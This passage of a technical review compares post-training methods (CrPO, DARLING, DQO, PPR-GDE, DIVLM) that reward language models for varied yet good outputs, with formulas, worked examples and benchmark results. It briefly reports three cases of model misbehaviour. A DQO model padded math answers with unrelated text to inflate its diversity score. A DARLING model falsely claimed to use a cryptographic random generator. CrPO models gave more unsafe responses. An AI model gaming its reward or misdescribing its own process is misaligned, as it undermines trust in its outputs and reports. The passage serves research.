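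These losses may come from the data rather than the weighting. The human stories from Reddit contain no examples of refusing a dangerous request or putting an answer in a required format. Plain DPO on the same stories might have done similar damage, but Samuel and colleagues did not include it in this comparison. They also didn't test whether mixing ordinary assistant data into the training would prevent the losses.

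### Adding novelty and surprise

Deviation reduces all the ways a story can differ to one or two distances. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) object in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* that such distances merge separate features, such as genre and tone, into one score. The workshop paper *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that emotional arcs and types of opening can still become uniform under training meant to preserve diversity.

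Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, add other scores to the weight. They argue that creative work is also novel, surprising and good, so their method, CrPO, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

λ(d) · diversity + λ(n) · novelty + λ(s) · surprise + λ(q) · quality

All four scores describe the chosen response, and each λ sets how much a score counts. With λ(d) = 1 and the others at 0, the formula has the same form as DDPO. The scores work as follows:

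- Diversity is the average embedding distance to the other chosen responses to the same prompt.
- Novelty starts from the average distance between the words within a response. The score is how far this average lies from the same average for the chosen responses as a whole.
- Surprise is the perplexity of the response under Gemma 2 27B, which is high when that model finds the text improbable.
- Quality is the score from a separate reward model.

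The novelty score doesn't compare ideas with each other. A response can score highly by jumping between unrelated subjects or by using an unusually narrow vocabulary, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. Two people could also express the same new idea in different words and get different scores.

For training data, Ismayilzada and colleagues gathered more than 200,000 responses that people had written for psychological tests of creativity. One test asks people to complete the sentence "It started raining and". The answer "I got wet" received a low rating, while one about levitating in front of witnesses received a high one. From the English responses, the researchers built 42,058 pairs for only 142 prompts. They therefore had far more responses per prompt for calculating diversity and novelty scores than most of the Reddit data provided.

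They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with each score alone, each score plus quality, the first three together, and all four. On new prompts, each single-score model did best on its own score. Adding the quality score raised quality but lowered the score the model was meant to improve. Even plain DPO on the same pairs did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so part of the gain came from the data, as with the Reddit stories. Here, people had rated the responses for creativity, so the ordinary preference pairs already taught the model to be creative.

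Ismayilzada and colleagues also varied each λ between 0 and 2, and found that 0.5 usually gave the largest gain. This is weak evidence about how strongly to favor novelty or diversity, because when training uses only one score, doubling its λ doubles the loss for every pair. That may change how quickly the model learns, but it doesn't change the weight of an unusual response relative to a typical one.

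On NoveltyBench, which uses different measures, the CrPO models gave more distinct answers than the existing models and the version with only supervised fine-tuning. However, the version with only fine-tuning had the highest utility, so the extra variety did not give the benchmark's imagined reader more value.

Human raters also preferred some of the CrPO models. Fifteen people recruited online compared pairs of sentence endings, without knowing that models had written them, and chose the more creative one. The model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines, including plain DPO and GPT-4o. The model that also used the quality score did slightly worse.

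The study was small, with four prompts and 320 comparisons spread evenly over five CrPO models and four baselines, or about 16 for each pairing. The researchers showed only each model's top four responses to a prompt, ranked by the sum of the automatic scores. Each comparison was between two single responses, so the results concern how creative one answer seems and can't show whether a model's answers differ from each other.

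Another limit is that the models may overuse a subject that is common in their training data. In the paper's sample endings for "At a sleepover we", the model trained with plain DPO, the one trained for novelty and quality, and the one trained with all four scores each wrote about conducting an experiment. About 40% of the training pairs came from tasks that asked for hypotheses, research questions or experiment designs. However, one ending per model is too little to establish a pattern.

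Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that the CrPO models were also more likely to give unsafe or toxic responses, even to harmless prompts. Answers to tests of "malevolent creativity", such as ways to take revenge on someone, make up only 1% of the training pairs, but the surprise score could increase their influence. Gemma's safety training should make harmful text improbable, so a harmful answer among the chosen responses may get a larger weight than a harmless one.

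## Can quality and variety be rewarded together in reinforcement learning?

DivPO, DDPO and CrPO learn from pairs of responses, which have to be built first. GRPO gives each response in a group its own reward, which can include a diversity score. Because the policy generates new responses at every step, the reward for an answer falls if that answer becomes common during training.

Li and colleagues built DARLING on this idea. For each prompt, training takes these steps:

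1. The policy generates eight responses.
2. An equivalence classifier compares them, and a program sorts equivalent responses into clusters.
3. Each response gets a diversity score D, the share of the other seven responses that are in different clusters.
4. A reward model gives each response a quality score r.
5. The program multiplies r by D, and GRPO uses the product as the reward.

### A classifier for longer answers

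The original NoveltyBench classifier accepts only 512 tokens, but a response in DARLING's training can have up to 1,024. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned ModernBERT-base, a small pre-trained language model, on 1,000 of NoveltyBench's labelled pairs to make a classifier that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. It was about as accurate as the original and did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini when they were prompted to judge the same pairs.

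The classifier reads the two responses without the user's request. In the earlier example about leather wallets, it may therefore treat two recommendations of Bellroy as different because they give different reasons, even though the user asked only for the name of a shop. A language model acting as judge could also read the request, but Li and colleagues thought this would take too much computation during training. In the released code, *DARLING*, their classifier runs on a server that the training program calls.

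### Multiplying quality by difference

The reward for response i is

R(i) = r(i) · D(i)

Suppose a group contains the four programming jokes from earlier, with the same diversity scores as before and hypothetical quality scores.

| Joke | Quality | Diversity score | Product | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
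| Paraphrase | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Managers | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| No idea | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.15 |

Rewarding quality alone would reinforce both versions of the dark-mode joke. Rewarding the product of quality and diversity reinforces only the no-idea joke. The manager joke is just as different from the rest, but its quality is too low to bring its reward above the group's average.

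The product also limits how far one idea can spread. If an idea makes up a share p of the policy's responses, its average diversity score is 1 − p, so its average reward is its quality times 1 − p. Consider a policy with two ideas, one with a quality of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. Their rewards are equal when the better idea makes up 60% of the responses:

0.9 · (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 · (1 − 0.4) = 0.36

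With very large groups and no KL penalty, training would settle at this point, while rewarding quality alone would put all the probability on the better idea. A third idea would become more likely only if its quality were above 0.36. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that the balance is different in smaller groups because subtracting the group's mean introduces a bias.

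### When every answer is the same

If all four jokes are equivalent, each has a diversity score of (4 − 4)/3, or 0. Every reward and every advantage is then 0, even if one version is much funnier than the others. Training for quality alone would at least teach the model to prefer the funnier version.

This affects the most repetitive policies most. If a policy gives the same answer 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain only that answer. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, 92% of the groups do.

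When a different response does appear in such a group, it gets a large boost. Each of the seven equivalent responses has a diversity score of 1/7, so with a quality of 0.9, each gets a reward of about 0.13. The different response needs a quality of just over 0.13 to get a higher reward. This can help a model recover an alternative it has almost stopped producing, but the alternative may be poor. By the calculation above, if the only other answer had a quality of 0.2, it would end up as about 18% of the responses.

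### Where zero is on the quality scale

If the reward is quality multiplied by diversity, more diversity lowers the reward when the quality score is negative. For example, if two responses both have a quality of −3 and their diversity scores are 2/3 and 1, their rewards are −2 and −3, so the more unusual response gets the lower reward.

Li and colleagues take their quality scores from Athene-RM-8B, a reward model trained on preferences. They normalize the diversity score to between 0 and 1, but their paper doesn't mention negative quality scores or describe any step that would make them positive.

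Even without negative scores, the position of zero affects the result. The Bradley–Terry model predicts preferences from differences between rewards, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change its predictions. It doesn't change the advantages in ordinary GRPO either, because subtracting the group's mean removes the added number. But it does change the product. The table shows the advantages for the same four jokes after adding a constant to all the quality scores.

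| Joke | Original scores | 1 subtracted from each | 10 added to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | −0.05 | +0.12 | −1.72 |
| Paraphrase | −0.05 | +0.12 | −1.72 |
| Managers | −0.05 | −0.22 | +1.62 |
| No idea | +0.15 | −0.02 | +1.82 |

After the subtraction, all the scores are negative, and training reinforces the two equivalent jokes slightly more than it would if it rewarded quality alone. After the addition, diversity almost entirely determines which jokes training reinforces, and even the weakest joke becomes more likely. DARLING increased variety in Li and colleagues' experiments, so most of their scores were probably positive.

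There are simple ways to avoid the problem. In their own reward based on embedding distance, Albalak and colleagues pass the quality score through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1. *Mode-conditioned Diversity Alignment* (MoDA), a method from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), adds quality and diversity instead of multiplying them, so the model can still learn about quality from a group of equivalent answers. It rewards diversity only in responses above a quality threshold, so a bad response can't gain reward by being unusual. MoDA sets this threshold for each prompt from the scores of five responses by the initial model.

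### Two changes to GRPO

DARLING also changes how GRPO turns rewards into updates. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so every response has the same total weight. A token in a 900-token response therefore counts a ninth as much as one in a 100-token response, and a long bad response is penalized less per token than a short one. DARLING averages the loss over all the tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight.

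DARLING's other change is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Both changes come from earlier work on GRPO. Li and colleagues' ordinary GRPO baseline also averages over all tokens but keeps the division, and this difference greatly affects the comparison.

### Results on open-ended requests

Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 WildChat prompts for ten epochs, with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). They compared DARLING with GRPO, DivPO and GRPO-Unlikeliness, a GRPO variant that gives higher rewards to responses the policy is unlikely to generate.

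For quality, they used three benchmarks with language models as judges:

- In AlpacaEval 2.0, which the DivPO experiments also used, GPT-4o is the judge. The win rates again include the correction for length.
- In ArenaHard, GPT-4o compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The scores in the table are for creative writing.
- In EQ-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares models on 32 creative writing prompts, and the results give each model an Elo rating, as in chess.

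| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard v2.0 | ArenaHard v1.0 | EQ-Bench | Distinct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 7.1% | 30.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 45.5% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 39.7% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.6% | 17.7% | 64.9% | 737 | 2.95 |
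| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 79.2% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5% | 84.2% | 76.4% | 1346 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 85.7% | 1531 | 4.26 |

GRPO improved both models on these measures but made them less varied, while DARLING avoided the loss of variety. DARLING left the 8B model's Distinct score about where it was before training. It raised the score of the 70B model, which started out much less varied, from 2.95 to 4.26. DivPO kept more variety than GRPO on the 8B model but had lower win rates. Li and colleagues did not train the 70B model with DivPO.

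DARLING did not improve quality over GRPO on every kind of prompt. On the other half of ArenaHard v2.0, which consists of hard mathematics and coding problems, the 8B model scored 6.4% before training, 33.9% after GRPO and 31.1% after DARLING. The margins of error overlap, so DARLING may not be worse than GRPO on these problems.

On EQ-Bench, the 8B model did best against similarly rated models on originality and avoiding clichés. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70B model chose 53 in all four printed responses. The DARLING version gave more varied answers (53, 73, 67 and 53), but it also claimed in every response to have generated the number, three times with a "cryptographically strong" generator, which a language model without tools does not have.

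### Which change produced the gain?

Unlike DARLING, the GRPO baseline in the main results has no diversity score and divides by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues tested these two changes separately on the 8B model.

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard v2.0, creative writing | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
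| Quality × four-word score | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × four-word score | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × cluster score | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × cluster score (DARLING) | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

The full gain in variety requires both changes. Removing the division from ordinary GRPO raises Distinct by only 0.20, and adding the cluster score while keeping the division raises it by 1.27. Together they raise it by 3.41, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

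Much of DARLING's gain in quality doesn't require a diversity score. DARLING beats the GRPO baseline by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval, and removing the division from GRPO accounts for 3.8 of them. On creative writing in ArenaHard, the same change accounts for 7.0 of the 7.7 points. The remaining 0.7 is much smaller than the margin of error of about three points in each direction.

The cluster score seems to help quality when the division stays in place, raising the creative-writing score from 61.1% to 69.7%. Either change alone can produce most of this gain, and combining them adds little. The four-word score also leads to about the same quality as the cluster score, but with much less variety by the Distinct measure. This makes it hard to attribute the better writing to the variety of ideas.

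These tests don't cover the 8B model's two largest gains, on EQ-Bench and ArenaHard v1.0, or any of the 70B results. The diversity score may have contributed more to those results. Li and colleagues also trained only one model for each method, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Li and colleagues also tried adding the two scores. Because the scores have different scales, they first standardized each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The resulting 8B model had a Distinct score of 5.23, compared with 5.49 when the scores were multiplied. Its win rate was 53.2% on AlpacaEval and 69.2% on creative writing in ArenaHard, so multiplication doesn't seem essential.

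For the four jokes, the standardized scores add up to −0.18 for each version of the dark-mode joke, −0.63 for the manager joke and +1.00 for the no-idea joke. As with the product, only the no-idea joke gains. Unlike the product, the sum stays the same when a constant is added to every quality score, and it works with negative scores. If the program standardizes within each group, the model can also learn about quality when all the responses are equivalent.

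Li and colleagues prefer the product because it is simpler and they don't have to choose a weight for each score. However, the position of zero on the quality scale has much the same effect as a weight. In the earlier example, adding 10 to the quality scores made diversity far more important.

### Why the standard deviation matters

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages in every group about the same size, whether the rewards differ by a lot or a little. For example, one group might contain four different jokes with qualities of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, while another contains four jokes that all have a quality of 0.80, two of which are equivalent.

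| Group | Largest advantage without division | Largest advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| All different, with tiny differences in quality | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| Equal quality, with two equivalent jokes | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Without division, the push away from repetition in the second group is 13 times as strong as the push towards the highest-scoring joke in the first. With division, it is the weaker of the two. The model then learns to favour one of four almost equally good jokes, even if the difference of 0.01 is just an error in the reward model's score.

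Li and colleagues attribute their result to such errors, treating each reward as true quality plus noise. When the responses are about equally good, most of the variation in their rewards is noise, and division enlarges it. When the rewards are reliable, division can help the model learn from small but real differences.

Other work supports this argument. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, derives a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for ordinary rewards, which don't depend on the other responses, subtracting the mean leaves the training objective unchanged but dividing by the standard deviation changes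 it.

Experiments on forecasting found a similar effect. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that the division makes models overconfident when they predict chance events. *AlphaBet* (2026) compared training with and without the division under two scoring rules. The division made the models' probabilities too extreme but left how often the most likely outcome was correct about the same. These studies concern the probabilities a model states, not the variety of its writing, so they are only indirect evidence about DARLING.

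Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Over five runs, the model used the correct format an average of 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% without the division, though accuracy was nearly the same. Standardizing each reward separately before combining them raised the format figure to 81%.

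Noise probably doesn't fully explain DARLING's results either. The version that adds the quality and diversity scores also divides quality by its standard deviation, which should enlarge the same errors, but its Distinct score was almost as high as DARLING's. That version divides the diversity score too, so diversity has about as much influence as quality. The results may depend on how strongly diversity counts compared with small differences in quality, and removing the division from the product is one way to make it count more.

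### Different ways to solve a problem

Mathematics gives cleaner evidence that variety can help a model explore, because a program can check the answers and the reward is either 1 or 0. Li and colleagues trained 4B and 14B Qwen3 base models, and used a separate classifier to identify solutions that follow the same strategy. Multiplying the reward by the diversity score favours rare strategies only when they work, since a wrong solution earns nothing. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, the 4B model solved 26.9% of problems in one attempt after DARLING and 23.4% after GRPO. With 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% at least once after DARLING and 53.4% after GRPO. The 14B model solved 36.1% with one attempt and 70.2% with 128 after DARLING, compared with 32.2% and 60.0% after GRPO. The paper's text puts the 14B gain with one attempt at 1.9 points, but its full results give 3.9. Removing the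 division from ordinary GRPO changed the 4B averages by no more than 0.1 points, so this change probably explains little of the improvement, although Li and colleagues did not test it with the diversity score included. A model that keeps several strategies is more likely to find one that solves a hard problem, and training can then reinforce it. On HMMT, the hardest of the benchmarks, the 4B model solved about 27% of problems within 128 attempts both before training and after GRPO, but 39% after DARLING. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

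### A test by another group

Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with DARLING on open-ended prompts. They kept the original training settings but changed the prompts and the reward model. They then generated 64 responses to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts.

A language-model judge rated the quality of the responses at 93.6 out of 100, up from 90.5 before training and higher than for any other model in the study. Variety hardly changed. The number of clusters rose from 18.1 to 20.5, which is within the margin of error, and the average embedding distance fell from 0.123 to 0.117. DARLING also left the variety of Llama 3.1 8B about where it started, so this is not necessarily a failure. Albalak and colleagues did not train a model for quality alone, so their results can't show whether DARLING prevented a loss of variety.

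The scale of the quality scores may also have affected the results. Albalak and colleagues' own reward, which uses embedding distance, raised the number of clusters to 37.1 while quality fell to 87.5. It converts the reward model's score with a logistic function centred on −5, which suggests that acceptable responses can have negative scores. They describe DARLING as using the raw score, and multiplying a negative score by the diversity score would favour repetition. The two methods also differ in how they measure diversity and how long they train, so only a run of DARLING with rescaled quality scores could show whether the scale mattered.

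## What other group rewards have been tried for open-ended text?

DARLING's reward combines a quality score with a count of the other responses that a classifier judges different. Researchers have tried replacing the count with a geometric measure of the whole set of responses or with labels for a story's genre and tone. They have also tried replacing the quality score with direct comparisons between responses.

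### Variety as volume

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, score all the responses to a prompt as one set. In their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), an encoder turns each response into a vector of length 1. A program then puts the cosine similarity of every pair into a matrix L and calculates its determinant. For two responses with similarity s, this is

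det(L) = 1 · 1 − s · s = 1 − s²

The determinant is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9, and 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5. It equals the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two vectors. That area is 1 when the vectors are at right angles and 0 when they point the same way. For three responses, the determinant is the squared volume of a slanted box, and larger sets form the equivalent shape in more dimensions. One exact duplicate flattens the shape, so the determinant falls to zero however different the other responses are.

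This is the main advantage over mean embedding distance, which can be high when a set contains only two ideas, each repeated several times.

To include quality, DQO maximizes the average of

r(1) + … + r(K) + α · log det(L)

minus the usual KL penalty, where α sets the weight of diversity. In geometric terms, a response's meaning sets the direction of its vector and its reward sets the length. For two responses, the squared area becomes

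exp(r(1)/α) · exp(r(2)/α) · (1 − s²)

At α = 1, lowering the similarity from 0.9 to 0.5 has the same effect as adding 1.37 to the total reward. Chen and colleagues show that when α equals the KL weight β, the ideal policy would sample sets with probability proportional to this squared volume times the responses' probabilities under the reference model. But a language model that generates each response separately can't match this distribution exactly. If it generates each of two jokes half the time, two samples will be the same joke half the time, while the ideal distribution gives sets with duplicates zero probability.

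The logarithm also falls towards minus infinity as the determinant approaches zero, so a single pair of near-copies could outweigh every reward in the group. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding 1 to each entry on the matrix's diagonal, which changes the determinant for two responses from 1 − s² to 4 − s². The same drop in similarity now raises the logarithm by only 0.16. They also divide the rewards by roughly their maximum, to put quality and diversity on similar scales.

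With this change, duplicates no longer reduce the score to zero. The table shows three hypothetical sets of four responses.

| Set | Mean embedding distance | Determinant | Determinant after adding 1 to the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated ideas, each given twice | 0.67 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Four ideas, all with similarity 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 11.8 |
| Four ideas, all with similarity 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 7.6 |

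The original determinant ranks the repeated ideas last, but the version used in training ranks them above four different ideas with similarity 0.8. Answers to the same request are commonly this similar, so the training version protects against repetition less in practice than the geometric argument implies.

Each response gets credit for how much the log-determinant falls when that response is removed from the set. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* also favours this form of credit. If two responses have a similarity of 0.9 and a third has a similarity of 0.5 to both, the third gets 0.60 and the first two get 0.44 each.

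### What DQO changed

Chen and colleagues first asked a model to recommend a city to visit. They trained a separate version with each of three rewards and sampled 100 answers from each version. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Reward | Different cities | Chance that two answers name different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | 6% |
| Quality and mean distance | 4 | 62% |
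| Quality and determinant | 11 | 71% |

When rewarded for quality alone, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times. With the mean-distance reward, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 answers, which fits the concern about repeated ideas. The determinant reward produced many more cities, but seven of the 11 appeared only once and the top three made up 86 answers. For someone who asks twice, most of the benefit came from rewarding variety at all rather than from the choice of measure.

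The main open-ended experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, with four responses per prompt. The baseline was PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that trains a separate model to estimate future reward. The table shows results on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, with ten responses per prompt. Li and colleagues also compared GRPO-Unlikeliness with DARLING.

| Training | Different four-word sequences | Reward of one response | Best reward in ten |
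|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 64% | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 70% | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 75% | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| DQO, α = 1 | 69% | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| DQO, α = 2 | 82% | 5.42 | 8.69 |

At α = 1, DQO improved on PPO in every column but was hardly better than GRPO-Unlikeliness, which doesn't need an encoder. At α = 2, DQO gave much more variety, but its reward for a single response fell below PPO's. The small differences in quality are also uncertain. For the same DQO settings, the paper gives the reward for a single response as 5.92 in three tables and 6.56 in two others. That gap is bigger than the gap between DQO and PPO.

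The results depend heavily on the number added to the diagonal. Reducing it from 1 to 0.1 raised the share of distinct four-word sequences to 96%, but lowered the reward of a single response from 6.56 to 3.44. Reducing it to 0.5 raised the share to 83% without lowering the reward.

Most of these measures count words, although DQO is meant to vary meaning. A small human study gives more direct evidence. For each of 18 prompts from the four tasks, people compared four DQO responses with four baseline responses and rated which set was more diverse on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no difference. DQO averaged 0.66 and never scored below 0.5.

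A separate test found that DQO had little benefit in mathematics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, used a language model to count the different approaches among 16 correct solutions. A 3B model averaged 2.30 approaches before training, 1.79 after GRPO and 1.85 after DQO. A 7B model averaged 1.96, 1.76 and 1.51, so it used fewer approaches after DQO than after GRPO. Encoders may respond more to a solution's wording than to its strategy. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses determinants to select varied responses from a pool after sampling, and notes that this method also depends on the encoder. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, instead use a language model to sort solutions by strategy, and give correct solutions more weight when their strategy is rare in the group.

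DQO also needs a reward model that scores the whole response. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the correct final answer to a math problem, the model gave the answer and then added unrelated text, which increased its diversity score.

### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

Even a good reward model may struggle to give meaningful scores to role-play, where answers differ in voice, personality and style. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* argues that it is easier to decide which of two answers is better. A coarse scale makes the problem worse. The judge that scored responses for the paper's GRPO baseline could give only whole numbers from 0 to 5, and once most responses get a 5, GRPO has little to learn from.

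The proposed method, PPR-GDE, works as follows:

1. The policy generates eight responses, and a program divides them into four random pairs.
2. A language model chooses the better response in each pair, then chooses again with the order reversed.
3. If it chooses the same response both times, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one. If it changes its choice, the program drops both responses from the update.
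4. The program adds a diversity reward, and a version of GRPO trains on the total.

Judging each pair in both orders guards against a judge that tends to favour whichever response comes first. The four pairs need eight judgements, as many as scoring each response separately. However, each response is compared with only one other. The second-best of the eight has a one-in-seven chance of being paired with the best and counted as a loser, and the second-worst can win if it is paired with the worst.

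The shortest winner in a group gets the full reward. Longer winners get a reward inversely proportional to their length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest gets half as much.

For diversity, the program splits the responses into subgroups and measures how far each embedding lies from its subgroup's average. It then rescales these distances to run from 0 to 1, as DDPO does with deviations. If the distances in a subgroup are too similar, every response in it gets zero. Even very different responses therefore get no reward if they are equally far from the average, as they always would be in a subgroup of two.

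A weight λ controls how much diversity counts. If λ is no larger than the basic reward for winning, an unusual losing response can't get a higher total reward than any winning one. This gives some protection against rewarding responses just for being odd.

### Role-play with less variety than before

The researchers trained three small models on 11,895 examples to answer in character. They then grouped the responses by embedding and counted the clusters.

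| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.28 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.08 | 1.97 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE produced between 15% and 47% more clusters than GRPO, in line with the paper's headline figure of 30%. This reduced the loss of variety, but all three models remained well below their original level.

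The researchers also tested the method on the 3B model, removing one part at a time. A language model rated how well the answers matched the character's style and how sensible their content was.

| Reward | Character style, out of 5 | Content, out of 5 | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Separate scores and diversity | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |
| Comparisons and diversity (PPR-GDE) | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |

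Adding diversity to the comparisons produced 23% more clusters and preserved the character's style, but the content rating, which was 3.11 before training, fell. Replacing the comparisons with separate scores produced far more clusters and much weaker role-play. The researchers conclude that comparisons keep diversity from outweighing quality. However, the two kinds of quality reward may have had different scales, so a smaller λ could have balanced quality and diversity better when using separate scores.

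Length may explain some of the remaining gain. In one printed example, a user asks an emperor what behaviour is immoral. The three GRPO answers are short, and all begin by condemning theft of public property and deceit within the family. The three PPR-GDE answers are about ten times as long, despite the penalty on longer winners, and mention greed, suspicion, envy and the abuse of law. They are more varied, but two still conclude that deceit is the worst offence, and one repeats a passage about envy word for word.

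### Rewarding genre, style and tone

An encoder may place two stories far apart without showing how they differ. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos therefore chose four features to vary: genre, style, tone and named entities, such as characters and places. They rejected distance measures as rewards because a model could learn to exploit them and because the measures often miss differences in style and narrative.

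Their method, DIVLM, starts before reinforcement learning. The researchers continued pre-training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 18 million tokens of fiction from 150 books. This model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they added back part of the difference between the ordinary instruction-tuned model and the base model:

new weights = weights after fiction + 0.6 · (instruction-tuned weights − base weights)

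They chose the factor of 0.6 using a separate set of prompts. Higher values made the model follow instructions better but reduced its variety.

In the second phase, the model writes ten stories for each prompt. A judge model, Gemma 3 12B, labels each story with one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action or dialogue) and one of three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral). The reward for each feature is highest when the labels are spread evenly. If eight of the ten stories are sombre, one is humorous and one is neutral, each sombre story gets 0.33 for tone and the other two each get 0.67.

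Names have no fixed list of categories, so DIVLM rewards a story when its names don't appear in the other nine. Suppose a story has two names, one unique and one that appears in four of the others. On average, its names appear in 22% of the other stories, and the reward is

(1 − 0.22)⁵ = 0.28

Because of the fifth power, even moderate repetition lowers the reward substantially. With an early version of this reward, the model more than doubled the number of different names per group, so the researchers changed the formula so that extra names no longer raised the reward.

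The quality score is the share of three checks that a story passes: it follows the prompt, has an ending and contains no comments about itself. None of these checks measures whether the story is enjoyable to read. Very short, incoherent or badly formatted stories get −1. The diversity reward, an average over the four features, counts only if a story passes at least two checks. A story that fails one check but has a perfect diversity reward still gets 1.67, more than the 1.60 for a story that passes all three with a diversity reward of 0.6.

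### What each phase contributed

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested the phases separately on 100 new prompts. In this table, quality is the average of the three checks and a coherence test, and feature variety is the average diversity reward. The paper halves its embedding distances to fit a 0-to-1 scale, so the distances here are twice the printed ones.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality | Stories with an ending | Feature variety | Embedding distance |
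|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.92 | 73% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Fiction phase only | 0.74 | 11% | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.99 | 99% | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Both phases (DIVLM) | 0.99 | 99% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Both phases, with distance as the diversity reward | 0.96 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The fiction phase produced most of the gain in feature variety but badly damaged the stories' endings, possibly because the researchers had cut the training books into passages of 500 to 800 tokens, most of which would stop mid-story. Reinforcement learning restored the endings and added more variety. It worked much better after the fiction phase than on the ordinary model, which probably produced fewer unusual stories to reinforce.

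However, the books may not be the main cause of the first gain. Adding back only 60% of the instruction tuning also moves the model closer to the base version, which is usually more varied. The researchers didn't test this change without the books.

The last row supports their decision not to reward distance. That model's stories were as far apart as DIVLM's by embedding distance, but its feature variety was even lower than after the fiction phase alone. DIVLM has an advantage on the features because it trained on them, so its large gain in embedding distance, which it didn't train on, is better evidence. Human-written stories for the same prompts averaged 0.59, so a gap remained.

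The results were weaker on Gemma 2 9B, where the researchers reused the settings they had chosen for Llama. Feature variety rose from 0.43 to 0.56 after the fiction phase and to 0.61 after both phases.

### Can the methods be ranked?

The methods would reward many pairs of stories differently. DQO and PPR-GDE might place two comedies with different plots far apart, but DIVLM would reward only their different names if they shared a genre and style. DIVLM would also reward the difference in tone between a tragic and a comic version of the same plot, even if the encoder placed the two versions close together.

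DQO, PPR-GDE and DIVLM also protect quality in different ways. DQO adds rewards and diversity together, so enough variety can compensate for a worse response. PPR-GDE keeps the winner of a comparison ahead of the loser if λ is small enough, but the winner may only be the better of two poor responses. DIVLM sets a minimum standard for stories and gives no extra reward for better writing above it.

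PPR-GDE's experiments, all on role-play, compare it only with PPO, GRPO and the untrained models, so they can't show whether it is better than other diversity methods. None of the three papers includes DARLING as a baseline or reports results on NoveltyBench. Their cluster counts, word counts and feature scores can't be compared directly.

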